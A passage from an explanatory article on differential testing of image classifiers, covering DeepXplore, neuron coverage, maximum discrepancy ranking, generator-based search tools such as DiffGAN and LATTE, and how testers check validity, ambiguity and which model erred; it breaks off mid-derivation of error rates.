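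The Android results are more reliable because the app's code cannot change, so all 6,000 disagreements probably do contain an error. The table lists disagreements under each network, which could suggest that the listed network made the mistake, but the comparison cannot determine which system gave the correct answer. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker, 2022) describes this as one of the main problems of differential testing. The counts are best read as numbers of inputs worth examining, and the photographs and steering scenes most need checking.

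### Does the neuron term help?

Pei and colleagues tested the effect of the neuron term by running the digit search three times with λ₂ = 0 and three times with λ₂ = 1, with 2,000 seeds. They measured the variety of the results by the average distance between a generated image and its seed, where distance is the sum of the changes to all the pixels.

| Run | Pixel distance, without → with | Neuron coverage, without → with | Disagreements, without → with |
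|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237.9 → 283.3 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 871 → 776 |
| 2 | 194.6 → 253.2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 789 → 680 |
| 3 | 170.8 → 182.7 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 734 → 658 |

Adding the neuron term moved the images 7 to 30% further from their seeds, raised coverage by just over one percentage point, and reduced the number of disagreements found by 10 to 14%. Pei and colleagues consider this a good trade-off, because many disagreements can have the same cause and a more varied set should expose more causes.

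The distance measure doesn't support that conclusion well. It compares each image with its own seed, not with the other images found, so a set of results could score highly even if they all showed the same fault. And because the lighting rule changes every pixel by the same amount, a greater distance from the seed just means a brighter or darker picture. The experiment therefore shows that the neuron term leads to larger changes in brightness, but not that the search found more kinds of error.

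Pei and colleagues also offer evidence that neuron activity reflects what a network has recognised. In LeNet-5, two images of the same digit shared about 74 active neurons on average, compared with about 46 for two images of different digits. This evidence links neuron activity to the digit in the picture, but a set of tests could activate the neurons for all ten digits and still contain no image that the network gets wrong.

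Harel-Canada and colleagues directly examined the link between coverage and errors. They took two standard methods for altering images to fool a network and added a term that spreads activity across more neurons. DeepXplore's term is similar but works on one neuron at a time. Using various settings, they generated 2,095 sets of 100 images for eight networks and measured how coverage correlated with the share of images that fooled the network. They found a strong positive correlation in only 2 of 64 comparisons and a negative correlation in 33. Giving the coverage term more weight reduced the attacks' average success rate from 65% to 35%.

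Raising coverage also tended to make the pictures less natural and the networks' answers less varied, even though the search is supposed to produce variety. In one test, Harel-Canada and colleagues started with 30 correctly classified images of each digit and altered them to raise coverage. The network then classified 45% of the altered images as 8s. Images of 8s activate more neurons than images of most other digits, so making a picture look more like an 8 was an easy way to raise coverage.

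These experiments fooled one network at a time, so they are evidence against using coverage to guide the search, but not against comparing models. They fit an earlier argument in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) that the faults credited to high coverage more likely come from the part of the search aimed at finding wrong answers. In DeepXplore, that part increases the difference between the models' scores.

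Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold at which a neuron counts as activated. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' eight networks, the original images covered 86% of the neurons on average with a threshold of 0 and 1.2% with a threshold of 0.75. A search can also quickly activate every neuron being measured, after which the tester can't use coverage to judge whether more tests are worth running. Pei and colleagues needed nine seeds and about seven seconds to activate every neuron outside the digit networks' fully connected layers, where some neurons are very hard to activate.

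Researchers have since proposed many other coverage measures, and these are disputed too. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) criticises a leading one from 2023 because its value can depend on the order of the tests, among other faults. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers and still lists the relation between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem. A tester who wants disagreements can reasonably set λ₂ to zero, since Pei and colleagues found more of them that way in their own runs. The tester can then get variety by using more varied seeds and more kinds of alteration.

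## Searching without access to a model's internals

DeepXplore calculates each step from the models' weights, which testers often cannot get. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) gives several common cases. A company may offer its model only through a cloud service that returns answers, an outside supplier may keep the model's design secret, and software for running compressed models on small devices often provides only the final output. A tester can still estimate a gradient by increasing one pixel value at a time and recording how the output changes. But this takes 784 extra predictions per step for a 28-by-28 greyscale image, and 150,528 for a 224-by-224 colour photograph, which has three values per pixel.

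Even when the weights are available, gradients may be almost zero at a seed input that the model classifies confidently, or hard to compute for changes such as adding snow to an image. A search that follows gradients also tends to stay close to its seed input.

Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. Some choose from existing images, and others make new ones with an image generator.

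### Ranking a pool of real photographs

The simplest approach is to run the models on a large pool of unlabelled photographs. The models may disagree on too many photographs to label, so the tester ranks the disagreements and labels only those at the top of the list. In *I Am Going MAD*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) used a version of this approach, which they call the maximum discrepancy competition, to compare eleven ImageNet classifiers.

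They rank disagreements by how far apart the two answers are in meaning, because mistaking a chihuahua for another breed of dog is a smaller error than mistaking it for a watermelon. The distances come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. The distance between two classes is the total weight of the links on the shortest path between them. A link whose more general end is at depth l has a weight proportional to 2⁻ˡ, so links between very general categories count most. By this measure, a fountain is 0.0859 from a church, while a drake is 0.0037 from an American coot, another water bird.

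Wang and colleagues downloaded 168,000 photographs from Flickr and ran all eleven classifiers on them. For each of the 55 pairs of classifiers, they selected the 30 photographs with the greatest distance between the two answers. They considered only photographs for which both classifiers gave their answers a probability of at least 0.8, and they limited how many could have the same predicted label. Five graduate students then judged whether each photograph contained the object each classifier had predicted.

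The students had 1,650 photographs to label, about 1% of the pool. This number depends on the number of classifiers but not on the size of the pool, so a tester can enlarge the pool without labeling more photographs. Adding a twelfth classifier would require labeling 330 more.

Exactly one classifier was right on 53.5% of the selected photographs, both were wrong on 13.6%, and both were right on 32.9%. The classifiers could disagree and both be right because some photographs showed two objects, such as guacamole in a mortar, and each classifier named one of them. So even with real photographs, about a third of the most extreme disagreements exposed no mistake. Wang and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by using only photographs with a single main object.

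The 0.8 threshold affects which faults the method finds. DeepXplore stops as soon as one model changes its prediction, usually on an input where that model has low confidence. The competition finds photographs to which two models confidently assign very different labels. Many of these mistakes came from context. Some classifiers confidently reported a snorkel in an underwater scene or a basketball on a basketball court when the object wasn't there. Such a fault is more useful to a developer than a borderline input because it suggests which other pictures the model will get wrong.

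Wang and colleagues also used the labels to rank the classifiers. The ranking mostly matched their accuracy on ImageNet (a rank correlation of 0.89), but VGG16BN (73.4% accuracy) ranked above ResNet101 (77.4%). Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the test only compares the models with one another and can't give any model's error rate, because it consists of extreme disagreements.

The highest-ranked inputs can also be similar to one another. *Exposing Semantic Segmentation Failures via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2021) applies the method to networks that label every pixel of an image. Requiring the selected images to cover different object categories made them more varied, and also requiring different object sizes increased the variety further.

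### Query by committee

Asking for labels where models disagree predates deep learning. In 1992 H. Sebastian Seung, Manfred Opper and Haim Sompolinsky proposed query by committee, a way to choose training examples. Several models learn from the same labelled data, and a person then labels an example on which they disagree most. With six models and two classes, a 3–3 split ranks above a 5–1 split. The models learn from the new label and the cycle repeats.

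Suppose the models must learn a cut-off between 0 and 1, and the labels so far show that it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Every model that fits the data has its cut-off in that range, so the models can disagree only on points within it. Labelling a point on which they disagree always narrows the range, whereas four out of five randomly chosen points would fall outside it and add no information.

In query by committee, the disagreements disappear as the models learn, whereas a tester keeps the models fixed and uses the label to decide which of them is wrong. Both uses require a pool of inputs with enough disagreements. In Aghababaeyan and colleagues' experiments, one pair of MNIST classifiers disagreed on only 82 of the 10,000 test images. A tester who wants more disagreements has to collect or generate more images.

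### Evolving pictures with a generator

An image generator is a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. Randomly changing pixels mostly adds noise, but slightly changing a latent vector usually produces another plausible picture, such as the same digit with a thicker stroke. In *SINVAD*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) proposed searching the generator's latent space, which is the set of all possible latent vectors, instead of the space of all possible images. Their generator came from a variational autoencoder, which has an encoder that turns pictures into latent vectors and a decoder that turns them back into pictures. A later paper on the same tool, *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, used the search to test the boundaries of two different networks.

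Aghababaeyan and colleagues' tool, DiffGAN, uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN. This consists of a generator that makes pictures and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. They assumed that a tester can't see the models' training data, so they trained the GAN on the test images and altered copies of them. DiffGAN then searches the latent space with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far:

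1. Draw 100 random latent vectors, each containing 100 numbers between −1 and 1.
2. Make new vectors by combining pairs of existing ones and adding small random changes.
3. Turn the vectors into pictures, run both models on each picture and save it if their answers differ.
4. Give each vector one score for divergence and another for diversity.
5. Keep the best vectors and return to step 2 until the time runs out.

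The divergence score of a latent vector z is

D(z) = ‖Y₁ − Y₂‖ + 1 if the models choose different classes, and
D(z) = ‖Y₁ − Y₂‖ if they choose the same class,

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the models' lists of class probabilities and ‖Y₁ − Y₂‖ is the straight-line distance between them. Suppose that for one picture the models give three classes the probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.50, 0.25, 0.25). The distance is 0.49, but both models choose the first class. For another picture they give (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) and (0.40, 0.45, 0.15). The distance is only 0.07, but the models disagree, so the score is 1.07. When two models choose the same class, the distance is always below 1, so the bonus ranks every disagreement above every agreement.

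The diversity score is

V(z) = minᵢ cosine distance(image(z), rᵢ),

where r₁, r₂ and so on are representative pictures, one from each cluster of similar disagreements saved so far. A new picture scores highly only if it is unlike all of them. Cosine distance compares the pattern of pixel values and ignores their overall scale, so a dimmer copy of a saved picture gains almost nothing. A copy shifted sideways could still score well, although it may show the same fault.

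DiffGAN selects vectors with NSGA-II, a standard algorithm for optimizing several goals at once. NSGA-II compares vectors on divergence and diversity separately, and prefers a vector if no other is better on one score and at least as good on the other. It also favours vectors that differ in how they trade off the two goals. In one-hour runs on two CIFAR-10 classifiers, searching for divergence alone found 109,146 disagreements, with a score of only 739 on a measure of variety. Searching for diversity alone found 14,538, with a variety score of 2,656. Using both goals found 80,700, with a score of 2,397, which keeps most of the disagreements and most of the variety.

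### DiffGAN's results

Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared DiffGAN with DRFuzz on eight pairs of models. DRFuzz alters seed images to find errors introduced in a new version of a model, and the researchers adapted it to save every disagreement. They left out DiffChaser, a similar tool for compressed models, because DRFuzz had outperformed it in earlier work. The table shows the average number of disagreements from three one-hour runs.

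| Task | What differed between the models | In the 10,000 test images | DRFuzz | DiffGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Architecture | 82 | 1,231 | 5,028 |
| MNIST | Alterations to training images | 95 | 1,529 | 4,340 |
| MNIST | Training algorithm | 268 | 3,355 | 7,397 |
| MNIST | Training settings | 112 | 1,180 | 5,643 |
| CIFAR-10 | Architecture | 1,993 | 34,510 | 80,842 |
| CIFAR-10 | Alterations to training images | 618 | 7,052 | 62,353 |
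| CIFAR-10 | Training algorithm | 959 | 9,670 | 66,080 |
| CIFAR-10 | Training settings | 1,750 | 23,523 | 74,530 |

On average, DiffGAN found about four times as many disagreements as DRFuzz, and human judges considered a larger share of its images valid. On MNIST, it found 2.2 to 4.8 times as many after one hour, but only 1.5 to 3.7 times as many after three. Its lead on CIFAR-10 stayed large. The CIFAR-10 models also disagreed on hundreds of ordinary test images, so a tester could have found many disagreements without a generator.

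A search like this can greatly exaggerate the difference between two models. The two models in the first MNIST pair made 74 and 50 mistakes on the test images. In a labelled sample of 1,000 DiffGAN pictures, only the first model was wrong on 742, only the second on 121, and both on 137. Counting the pictures that only one model got wrong, the first looks about six times as bad as the second, because the search happened to find many pictures of a kind that the first model often misclassifies.

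The labelled pictures can still help to decide which model to trust. Aghababaeyan and colleagues used them to train a small model that predicts from a picture which of the two classifiers will be right. For the first pair, it chose correctly on 87% of a mixed set of DiffGAN and DRFuzz pictures, compared with 78% when it learned from DRFuzz pictures alone. Always trusting the second classifier would have been right about 75% of the time if the test set had the same proportions as the labelled samples, so the DRFuzz pictures added little and the DiffGAN pictures added more.

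The generator and a final filter limit what DiffGAN can find. The generator learned from the existing test images, and the filter removes generated images that don't closely resemble any real one. If the test set has no images of cars in snow, DiffGAN is unlikely to produce any.

### Covering the latent space systematically

A tester can also spread tests over the latent space without looking at the models' answers until the end. *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) describes CIT4DNN, a tool that does this with combinatorial testing. Engineers use this method when software has so many settings that trying every combination would take too long. Their tests instead include every combination of values for any two or three settings.

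CIT4DNN's latent vectors for handwritten digits have nine numbers, and the tool divides the range of each into 20 intervals. Covering every combination of intervals would take 20⁹ pictures, or 512 billion. CIT4DNN instead covers every combination for any three of the nine numbers. There are 84 ways to choose three numbers and 20³ = 8,000 combinations for each choice, or 672,000 in total. Each picture covers 84 of these, and the tool needed only 14,658 pictures. The plan depends on the size of the latent space but not on the task, so testers can reuse it with another generator whose latent space is the same size.

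Two LeNets disagreed on 768 of these pictures, or 5%. Dola and colleagues then generated rare pictures from latent vectors in an outer band that contains about 0.01% of the probability. The LeNets disagreed on 3,145 of 16,073 rare pictures, or 20%. The share rose from 19 to 25% for photographs of house numbers and from 24 to 27% for pictures of clothing. It did not rise for simulated driving scenes, where two steering networks counted as disagreeing only if they steered in opposite directions and their outputs differed by more than 5% of the normal range. Dola and colleagues expect vectors too far out to produce pictures unlike the training data, so some of the extra disagreements may be on pictures that nobody could label.

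Which tool finds more disagreements depends on how long each runs. SINVAD found 842 in five hours on the digit classifiers supplied with it, while a single pass of CIT4DNN found 671. Two passes of CIT4DNN found 1,339 in 50 seconds.

### Stepping towards another class

LATTE, the tool in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, starts from a seed on which both models agree and moves towards an example of another class, called the anchor. An encoder turns the seed and the anchor into latent vectors z_seed and z_anchor, and LATTE computes

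z′ = z_seed + (E/10) · (z_anchor − z_seed).

The default is E = 3, which moves the seed 30% of the way to the anchor. The mixture may not correspond to a realistic picture, so LATTE quantises it, replacing each part with the nearest entry in a fixed list of 512 that the autoencoder learned in training. The decoder then turns the result into a picture, and both models classify it. LATTE makes one picture from each combination of seed and anchor and does not use their classifications to improve it.

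The evaluation covered five datasets and ten models, but the two-model tests used only three pairs of models. Each tool generated 10,000 images, and the table shows how many caused a disagreement, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | SINVAD | CIT4DNN | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 264 | 718 | 2,756 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 676 | 2,696 | 4,726 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 738 | 2,463 | 4,991 |

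All three tools generated and tested their pictures in 9 to 14 seconds, not counting the time to train their generators. The disagreements LATTE found also involved a wider range of class pairs, even when the same number of disagreements was compared from each tool.

LATTE's high disagreement counts may overstate how good its search is. The two house-number classifiers are each about 96% accurate on ordinary images, yet they disagreed on half of LATTE's pictures. A picture that is 30% of the way from a 3 to an 8 may be a difficult 3, but it may also be neither digit. Raising E produces more disagreements but also moves the pictures further from their seeds. The evaluation compared the tools on this distance only in tests of a single model, so we don't know how much of LATTE's lead in the two-model tests comes from more ambiguous pictures. Each tool also used its own generator, which may explain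 part of the difference.

### Comparing one model with itself

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018) call *DLFuzz* a differential method, although it needs only one model. It slightly alters a picture x to make x′ and compares the model's answers, f(x) and f(x′). As with two models, if the answers differ, at least one is wrong, provided that both pictures have the same correct answer.

DLFuzz doesn't need a second model, but it has to keep its changes too small to notice. Guo and colleagues checked all 366 altered pictures from their experiments and found that each still showed the same thing as the original. DLFuzz chooses its changes by following the gradient of an objective that lowers the score of the current class, raises the scores of the next most likely classes and activates selected neurons. This requires access to the model's weights, so DLFuzz isn't a black-box method.

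DLFuzz generated more than four times as many error-revealing pictures as DeepXplore from the same number of seeds. The counts aren't directly comparable, though, because DeepXplore moves to the next seed after its first success, while DLFuzz can save several pictures from one seed.

Comparing a model's answers before and after a tiny change to the input reveals answers that change too easily, but not mistakes that the model makes consistently. If a classifier reports a snorkel in every underwater scene, it will usually give the same wrong answer both times, whereas a second model might disagree. Comparing two similar models can also miss errors, because the same alteration may fool both. Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite an MNIST experiment in which only 18 of 10,000 pictures altered to fool a network also produced a disagreement between the models compared.

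LATTE's one-model tests use the same before-and-after comparison. They are the only LATTE tests that include Mimicry, Weissl and colleagues' tool, because Mimicry's search targets the boundary of a single model. Depending on the model, LATTE produced 9 to 29% more changed answers than Mimicry and six to ten times as many as SINVAD. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the counts were 6,284 for LATTE, 5,429 for Mimicry and 815 for SINVAD. LATTE's advantage over Mimicry was larger in time, at 51 seconds compared with 198.

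### Choosing a method

| Method | Needed from the models | Main cost | Starting material | Typical faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Weights | A gradient for every step | Seed inputs | Changes near a seed that affect the models differently |
| Maximum discrepancy | Answers and their probabilities | Running every model on the whole pool | A large pool of real photographs | Confident mistakes, often caused by context |
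| DiffGAN | Probabilities for all classes | Training a generator, then hours of search | Images to train the generator, but no seeds | Varied disagreements on pictures like those in the test set |
| CIT4DNN | Answers | Training a generator, then seconds or minutes | Images to train the generator, but no seeds | Mistakes on unusual combinations of features |
| LATTE | Answers | Training a generator, then seconds | Seeds and examples of other classes | Disagreements on pictures between two classes |
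| DLFuzz | Weights of one model | A gradient for every step | Seed inputs | Answers that change after a tiny alteration |

A tester with a large pool of real inputs should usually start with it, because this requires no generator and the models could receive such inputs in real use. A generator becomes worthwhile when the models agree on nearly everything in the pool. If a cloud service returns only its final answer, DiffGAN's divergence score can't distinguish near-disagreement from complete agreement, so its search loses most of its guidance. CIT4DNN and LATTE still work, as does ranking a pool by WordNet distance, although the tester then cannot exclude low-confidence answers.

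## Checking the inputs found and deciding which model is wrong

A search can return thousands of disagreement inputs in an hour, but that number is a poor guide to how faulty the target is. Some of the inputs show nothing recognisable, some have two defensible answers, some are mistakes by the pseudo-oracle, and many repeat a fault the tester already knows about. A tester can sort them by asking four questions in order:

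1. Is the input valid? If a person can't tell what it shows, discard it.
2. Does it have one correct answer? If both models' answers are defensible, record the input as ambiguous and blame neither model.
3. Which model gave the correct answer? It may be neither.
4. Is the mistake a new fault, or another example of one already on the list?

### Is the input valid?

*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* points out that a classifier will process any picture of the right size, however meaningless. A disagreement on a meaningless picture therefore looks the same to the tester as one on a meaningful picture.

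Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, automatically screened images from the test generators DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic. They trained a variational autoencoder on the same images as the classifiers and measured how well it reproduced each generated image, because an autoencoder usually reproduces unfamiliar images badly. For handwritten digits, they set the cutoff at the value that best separated real digits from images of clothing.

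By this test, an average of 42% of the generated pictures were invalid, but the share depended on the kind of alteration. For all four handwritten-digit classifiers, more than 90% of DeepXplore's pictures with a rectangle failed, compared with fewer than 1% of those with small specks. The share also depended on the validator. The autoencoder rejected 36 to 46% of DLFuzz's pictures for three of the digit classifiers and under 1% for the fourth, while PixelCNN++, a different generative model, rejected all of them.

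Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked people to judge validity instead. They ran five generators, adapting DeepXplore to test a single model, and started from pictures of a 5 or, for ImageNet, a pizza. Each generator produced 100 pictures of handwritten digits, 100 of house numbers and 20 for ImageNet, skipping any dataset it did not support. Two of 220 paid assessors looked at each picture and either chose a class or answered that it showed none. Riccio and Tonella left out pictures whose validity the two assessors disagreed about, and compared the remaining verdicts with those of two automatic validators, one of them the autoencoder check from 2021. The table shows some of the results. Its last column counts only pictures that people accepted.

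| Generator and task | 2021 validator accepted | People accepted | Still showed the original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, handwritten digits | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| DLFuzz, handwritten digits | 37% | 100% | 99% |
| SINVAD, handwritten digits | 97% | 100% | 58% |
| DeepXplore, house numbers | 51% | 77% | 79% |
| SINVAD, house numbers | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| SINVAD, ImageNet | 100% | 60% | 83% |

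Overall, the automatic validators agreed with the human assessors 78% of the time, but they did far worse on DeepXplore's handwritten digits. The assessors agreed on 93 of these pictures, judging 75 valid and 18 invalid. The 2021 validator accepted all 18 invalid pictures and rejected 65 of the valid ones. Of the 28 pictures it accepted, 64% were invalid, compared with 19% before filtering.

The automatic validators measured how closely a picture resembles the training data, while the human assessors judged whether it had a recognisable answer. Digits in the MNIST collection have a black background, which DeepXplore can turn grey. People can still read the digit, but the autoencoder was trained only on black backgrounds. ImageNet photographs are so varied that both validators accepted every generated picture, including some that people saw as a jumble of unrelated parts. A validator is useful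 for judging whether training prepared a model for a picture, but not whether people can recognise what it shows. The 42% figure therefore doesn't estimate the share of pictures that people would find unreadable.

Dola and colleagues also added the autoencoder's score to DeepXplore's objective, which steers the search towards familiar-looking pictures. Starting from 200 seeds for each of the four digit classifiers, the modified search found 191 tests that the autoencoder accepted, compared with 36 for the original. Across all eight classifiers in the study, the average time per accepted test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. Since the same autoencoder was used both to guide the search and to check the results, we don't know whether people would also accept more of the pictures.

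The table's last column matters if a tester uses the seed's label to decide which model is wrong. People accepted 90% of SINVAD's house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. In a test of one model, the other 91% are false alarms. They can still be useful for comparing two models, because a clear 1 is a valid input even if the search started from a 5. But the correct answer is then 1, and a tester who kept the old label could blame the model that got it right.

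### Newer generators and validators

More advanced generators still produce invalid pictures. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, had 364 people judge pictures that fooled a classifier. When the search made larger changes, both assessors of each pizza picture from the diffusion model accepted it as valid, and 86% of these pictures still showed a pizza. But both assessors accepted only 40% of the model's handwritten digits, compared with 74% of those from a much simpler variational autoencoder.

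Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, made the generator's pictures more typical by moving each latent vector w towards the average vector w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

At ψ = 1 nothing changes, and a smaller ψ gives more typical but less varied pictures. After an automatic screen, people checked 25 pictures of digits near a decision boundary for each value of ψ. They accepted 20 at ψ = 0.6, 17 at ψ = 0.5 and 11 at ψ = 1, so more than half of the pictures that passed the screen at ψ = 1 failed the human check. The best value of ψ is uncertain because the samples are small.

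Another approach is to ask people only about doubtful cases. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, tested this on photographs of power-grid equipment with simulated snow, rain and fog, and on a public collection of altered images. Their tool compares each altered picture with its original using 13 similarity measures, from which a small classifier predicts whether the alteration is acceptable. When the classifier isn't confident enough about any of the remaining pictures, a person labels a batch of them and the classifier trains again. Its average accuracy was 97%, higher than two earlier validators achieved with the same amount of human labelling. The method needs an original to compare with, so it suits altered photographs better than pictures generated from scratch.

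### Ambiguous inputs

A valid picture can have more than one defensible answer. A handwritten 4 with an almost closed top might also be a 9, so if one model answers 4 and the other 9, the disagreement doesn't reveal a fault in either. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) call an input x truly ambiguous if P(c | x) > 0 for more than one class c, where P(c | x) is the probability that x belongs to c. An invalid input has zero probability for every class.

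This definition depends on the task, not on any model, so an input close to a model's decision boundary need not be ambiguous. Weiss and colleagues took the 300 MNIST test images, out of 10,000, for which a classifier was most uncertain, and considered only 18 of them possibly ambiguous. Some of the others were invalid, and some were clear digits that the classifier handled badly. Testers are looking for those clear digits, so discarding every low-confidence disagreement as ambiguous would remove real faults.

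The most informative way to record an ambiguous input is with a probabilistic label, such as 50% for 4 and 50% for 9. A tester could estimate the percentages by asking several people, although careless answers would also make a clear picture look ambiguous. The labelled input can still reveal some faults. If the target answers 7, it is wrong. If it answers 4 with 99% confidence, it is overconfident, even though 4 is a defensible answer.

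A picture is ambiguous under the literal definition even if its second class has a probability of 0.1%, so a tester needs a cut-off. In the ambiguous test sets that Weiss and colleagues released, the probabilities of the two classes differ by at most 0.25, so the split can be as uneven as 62.5% to 37.5%.

Retraining on ambiguous pictures can't teach a model to choose between the two plausible classes, because the pictures don't contain the information needed to choose. Weiss and colleagues trained digit classifiers on ordinary images plus 20,000 ambiguous ones. On new ambiguous digits, the classifiers' first answer was correct 53% of the time, but one of their top two answers was correct 98% of the time. The classifiers had learned which two digits were plausible, but chose between them with little better accuracy than guessing.

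### Ways to decide which model is wrong

A person's label is usually the most reliable, provided that the person doesn't see the models' answers and can reply "none" or "more than one". But some tasks are difficult for people too. In Riccio and Tonella's study, pairs of assessors agreed on whether an image was valid for 93 to 99% of handwritten digits, depending on the generator, but for only 68 to 76% of house numbers.

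A stronger model can label inputs more cheaply than people can. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) uses a model that handles both images and text to relabel generated pictures. To evaluate a tool that alters inputs to cause failures, *XMutant* (2025) had ChatGPT judge whether each altered text was positive, negative or invalid. Because ChatGPT's answers varied, the study averaged five judgments of each text. Repetition reduces random variation but can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. A tester should therefore compare the judge's labels with human labels on a sample of disagreement inputs, which may be harder than the inputs used to measure the judge's accuracy.

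If the pseudo-oracle is much more accurate than the target, the tester could simply trust it. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with the stronger MPL, MPL was right in about 90% of the cases where exactly one model was correct. They used ordinary photographs, though, and a search may find a larger share of inputs on which the stronger model fails.

A tester can also use a rule that the answers must satisfy, which can expose a mistake without anyone knowing the correct answer. For a model that detects glasses, for instance, changing a person's eyebrows should make no difference. Chen and colleagues flag a fault when

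|Fₜ(x′) − Fₜ(x)| > τ,

where x and x′ differ only in an irrelevant feature, Fₜ is the model's raw score for class t, and τ is the largest change the tester will tolerate. If only the target's answer changes with the eyebrows, the target is wrong on at least one of the two pictures. Like DLFuzz's before-and-after comparison, the rule misses consistent mistakes. It can also give false alarms, because image generators don't separate features perfectly. Adding glasses, for example, may slightly change the eyebrows.

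A majority vote among three or more models takes little effort but is less reliable. Pei and colleagues used one to label the 100 generated images in their retraining experiment. But DeepXplore's search keeps every model except one predicting the seed's class, so with three models the majority will usually choose that class. The vote therefore adds little to the assumption that the image still shows the same digit.

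The size of the gain, 1 to 3 percentage points more than with random or adversarial images, is also puzzling. The classifiers misclassified only 1.0 to 1.7% of ordinary test images, so correcting all of those errors couldn't raise accuracy by three points. Perhaps the retraining started from less accurate versions of the classifiers, the test used other images, or the random and adversarial images lowered accuracy.

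### How a vote can spread a mistake

Suppose three models classify handwritten digits. Models A and B were trained on American handwriting, and model C was also trained on European handwriting, in which a 7 often has a bar through it. A and B classify a crossed 7 as a 4, while C classifies it correctly.

A search finds 100 pictures on which A and B agree with each other but not with C. C is wrong on 60 of them. The other 40 are crossed 7s that A and B both read as 4s, so the majority vote labels them as 4s. When the developers retrain C on the 100 pictures with the vote's labels, it corrects some of its mistakes but also learns to read a crossed 7 as a 4.

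The usual accuracy test may not reveal the damage. Suppose C originally classified 970 of 1,000 test images correctly, including all ten crossed 7s. Retraining corrects 15 of its other mistakes and makes it wrong on the ten crossed 7s, so its score rises to 975. All three models now agree on crossed 7s, which means that comparing them can no longer expose the fault. (Even a unanimous vote can be wrong, as it would be here.)

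To guard against this, a person should label a separate sample of the pictures for each outvoted model before retraining. A random sample of 20 pictures on which C was outvoted would include about eight crossed 7s, enough to reveal the pattern.

### Counting distinct faults

Many disagreement inputs can have the same cause, so to count faults, a tester has to group the target's mistakes by cause. The tester can first sort the mistakes by the correct answer and the target's answer, for example grouping all the 7s it classified as 4s, and then use a clustering program to group similar pictures.

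Someone then has to work out what the images in each group have in common, which may take only a few examples. Riccio and Tonella cite a study by Attaoui and colleagues in which people identified common causes as well with five images as with 10 to 15.

In an ordinary program, an engineer can check whether two failures have the same cause by fixing one and seeing whether the other disappears. This is harder with a neural network, because retraining can change its answers to many unrelated inputs. The tester can instead collect new pictures with the suspected feature, such as the bar on a crossed 7. If the target model gets crossed 7s wrong much more often than plain ones, the bar is probably part of the cause.

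### From 1,000 disagreements to nine faults

In this invented example, a search returns 1,000 inputs on which two digit classifiers, a target and a pseudo-oracle, disagree. Two people label every picture separately, without seeing the models' answers. At nine seconds per picture, this takes five hours of work in total. Their labels differ on 120 pictures, and a third person spends a minute on each, which adds two hours. A script then compares the final labels with the models' answers.

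| Result | Inputs | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 220 | Discard |
| Ambiguous, both answers defensible | 130 | Record a probabilistic label |
| Only the target wrong | 340 | Group by cause |
| Only the pseudo-oracle wrong | 250 | Keep as tests for future versions of the target |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 60 | Group by cause |

The target is wrong on 400 of the pictures. Blaming it for every disagreement would have been a mistake in the other 600 cases.

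A clustering program sorts the 400 pictures into 40 groups. The tester looks at five from each group, which takes an hour at 18 seconds per picture. Many groups seem to have the same cause, leaving 12 suspected faults. Collecting new pictures to test them takes 15 minutes per fault, or three hours in total, and nine of the 12 are confirmed. The tester has now spent 11 hours of people's time to find nine distinct faults.

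Labelling a random 200 of the 1,000 pictures first would take a fifth of the time needed to label them all, and would estimate the share on which the target is wrong to within about seven percentage points. The sample might also show that the search is producing too many invalid pictures to be worth continuing. But it could easily miss a rare fault. If only five of the 1,000 pictures show a particular fault, the chance that the sample includes none of them is about 0.8⁵, or 33%.

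## What disagreement reveals about how often models fail

A search for disagreements can prove that a model has faults, but the number it finds doesn't measure how often the model fails in use. To learn about the failure rate, a tester needs the disagreement rate on inputs drawn at random from the model's actual work. Aghababaeyan and colleagues' first pair of handwritten-digit classifiers, for example, disagreed on only 0.82% of ordinary test images. DiffGAN found an average of 5,028 disagreements between the same two classifiers in an hour, and would have found more in two hours.

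Dividing the 5,028 by the number of pictures generated doesn't show how often the models fail, because the result measures how good the search is at finding inputs on which they disagree. Most of a search's results can come from a fault that affects one real input in a million, while a fault that affects one in a hundred can be missing if the generator never produces that kind of picture.

A random sample avoids both problems. If two models disagree on 50 of 1,000 inputs drawn from actual use, their disagreement rate is 5%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points.

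### From disagreements to errors

Suppose every input has one correct answer. Let e₁ and e₂ be the two models' error rates and d their disagreement rate. Let w be the share of inputs on which the models give different wrong answers, and s the share on which they give the same wrong answer.

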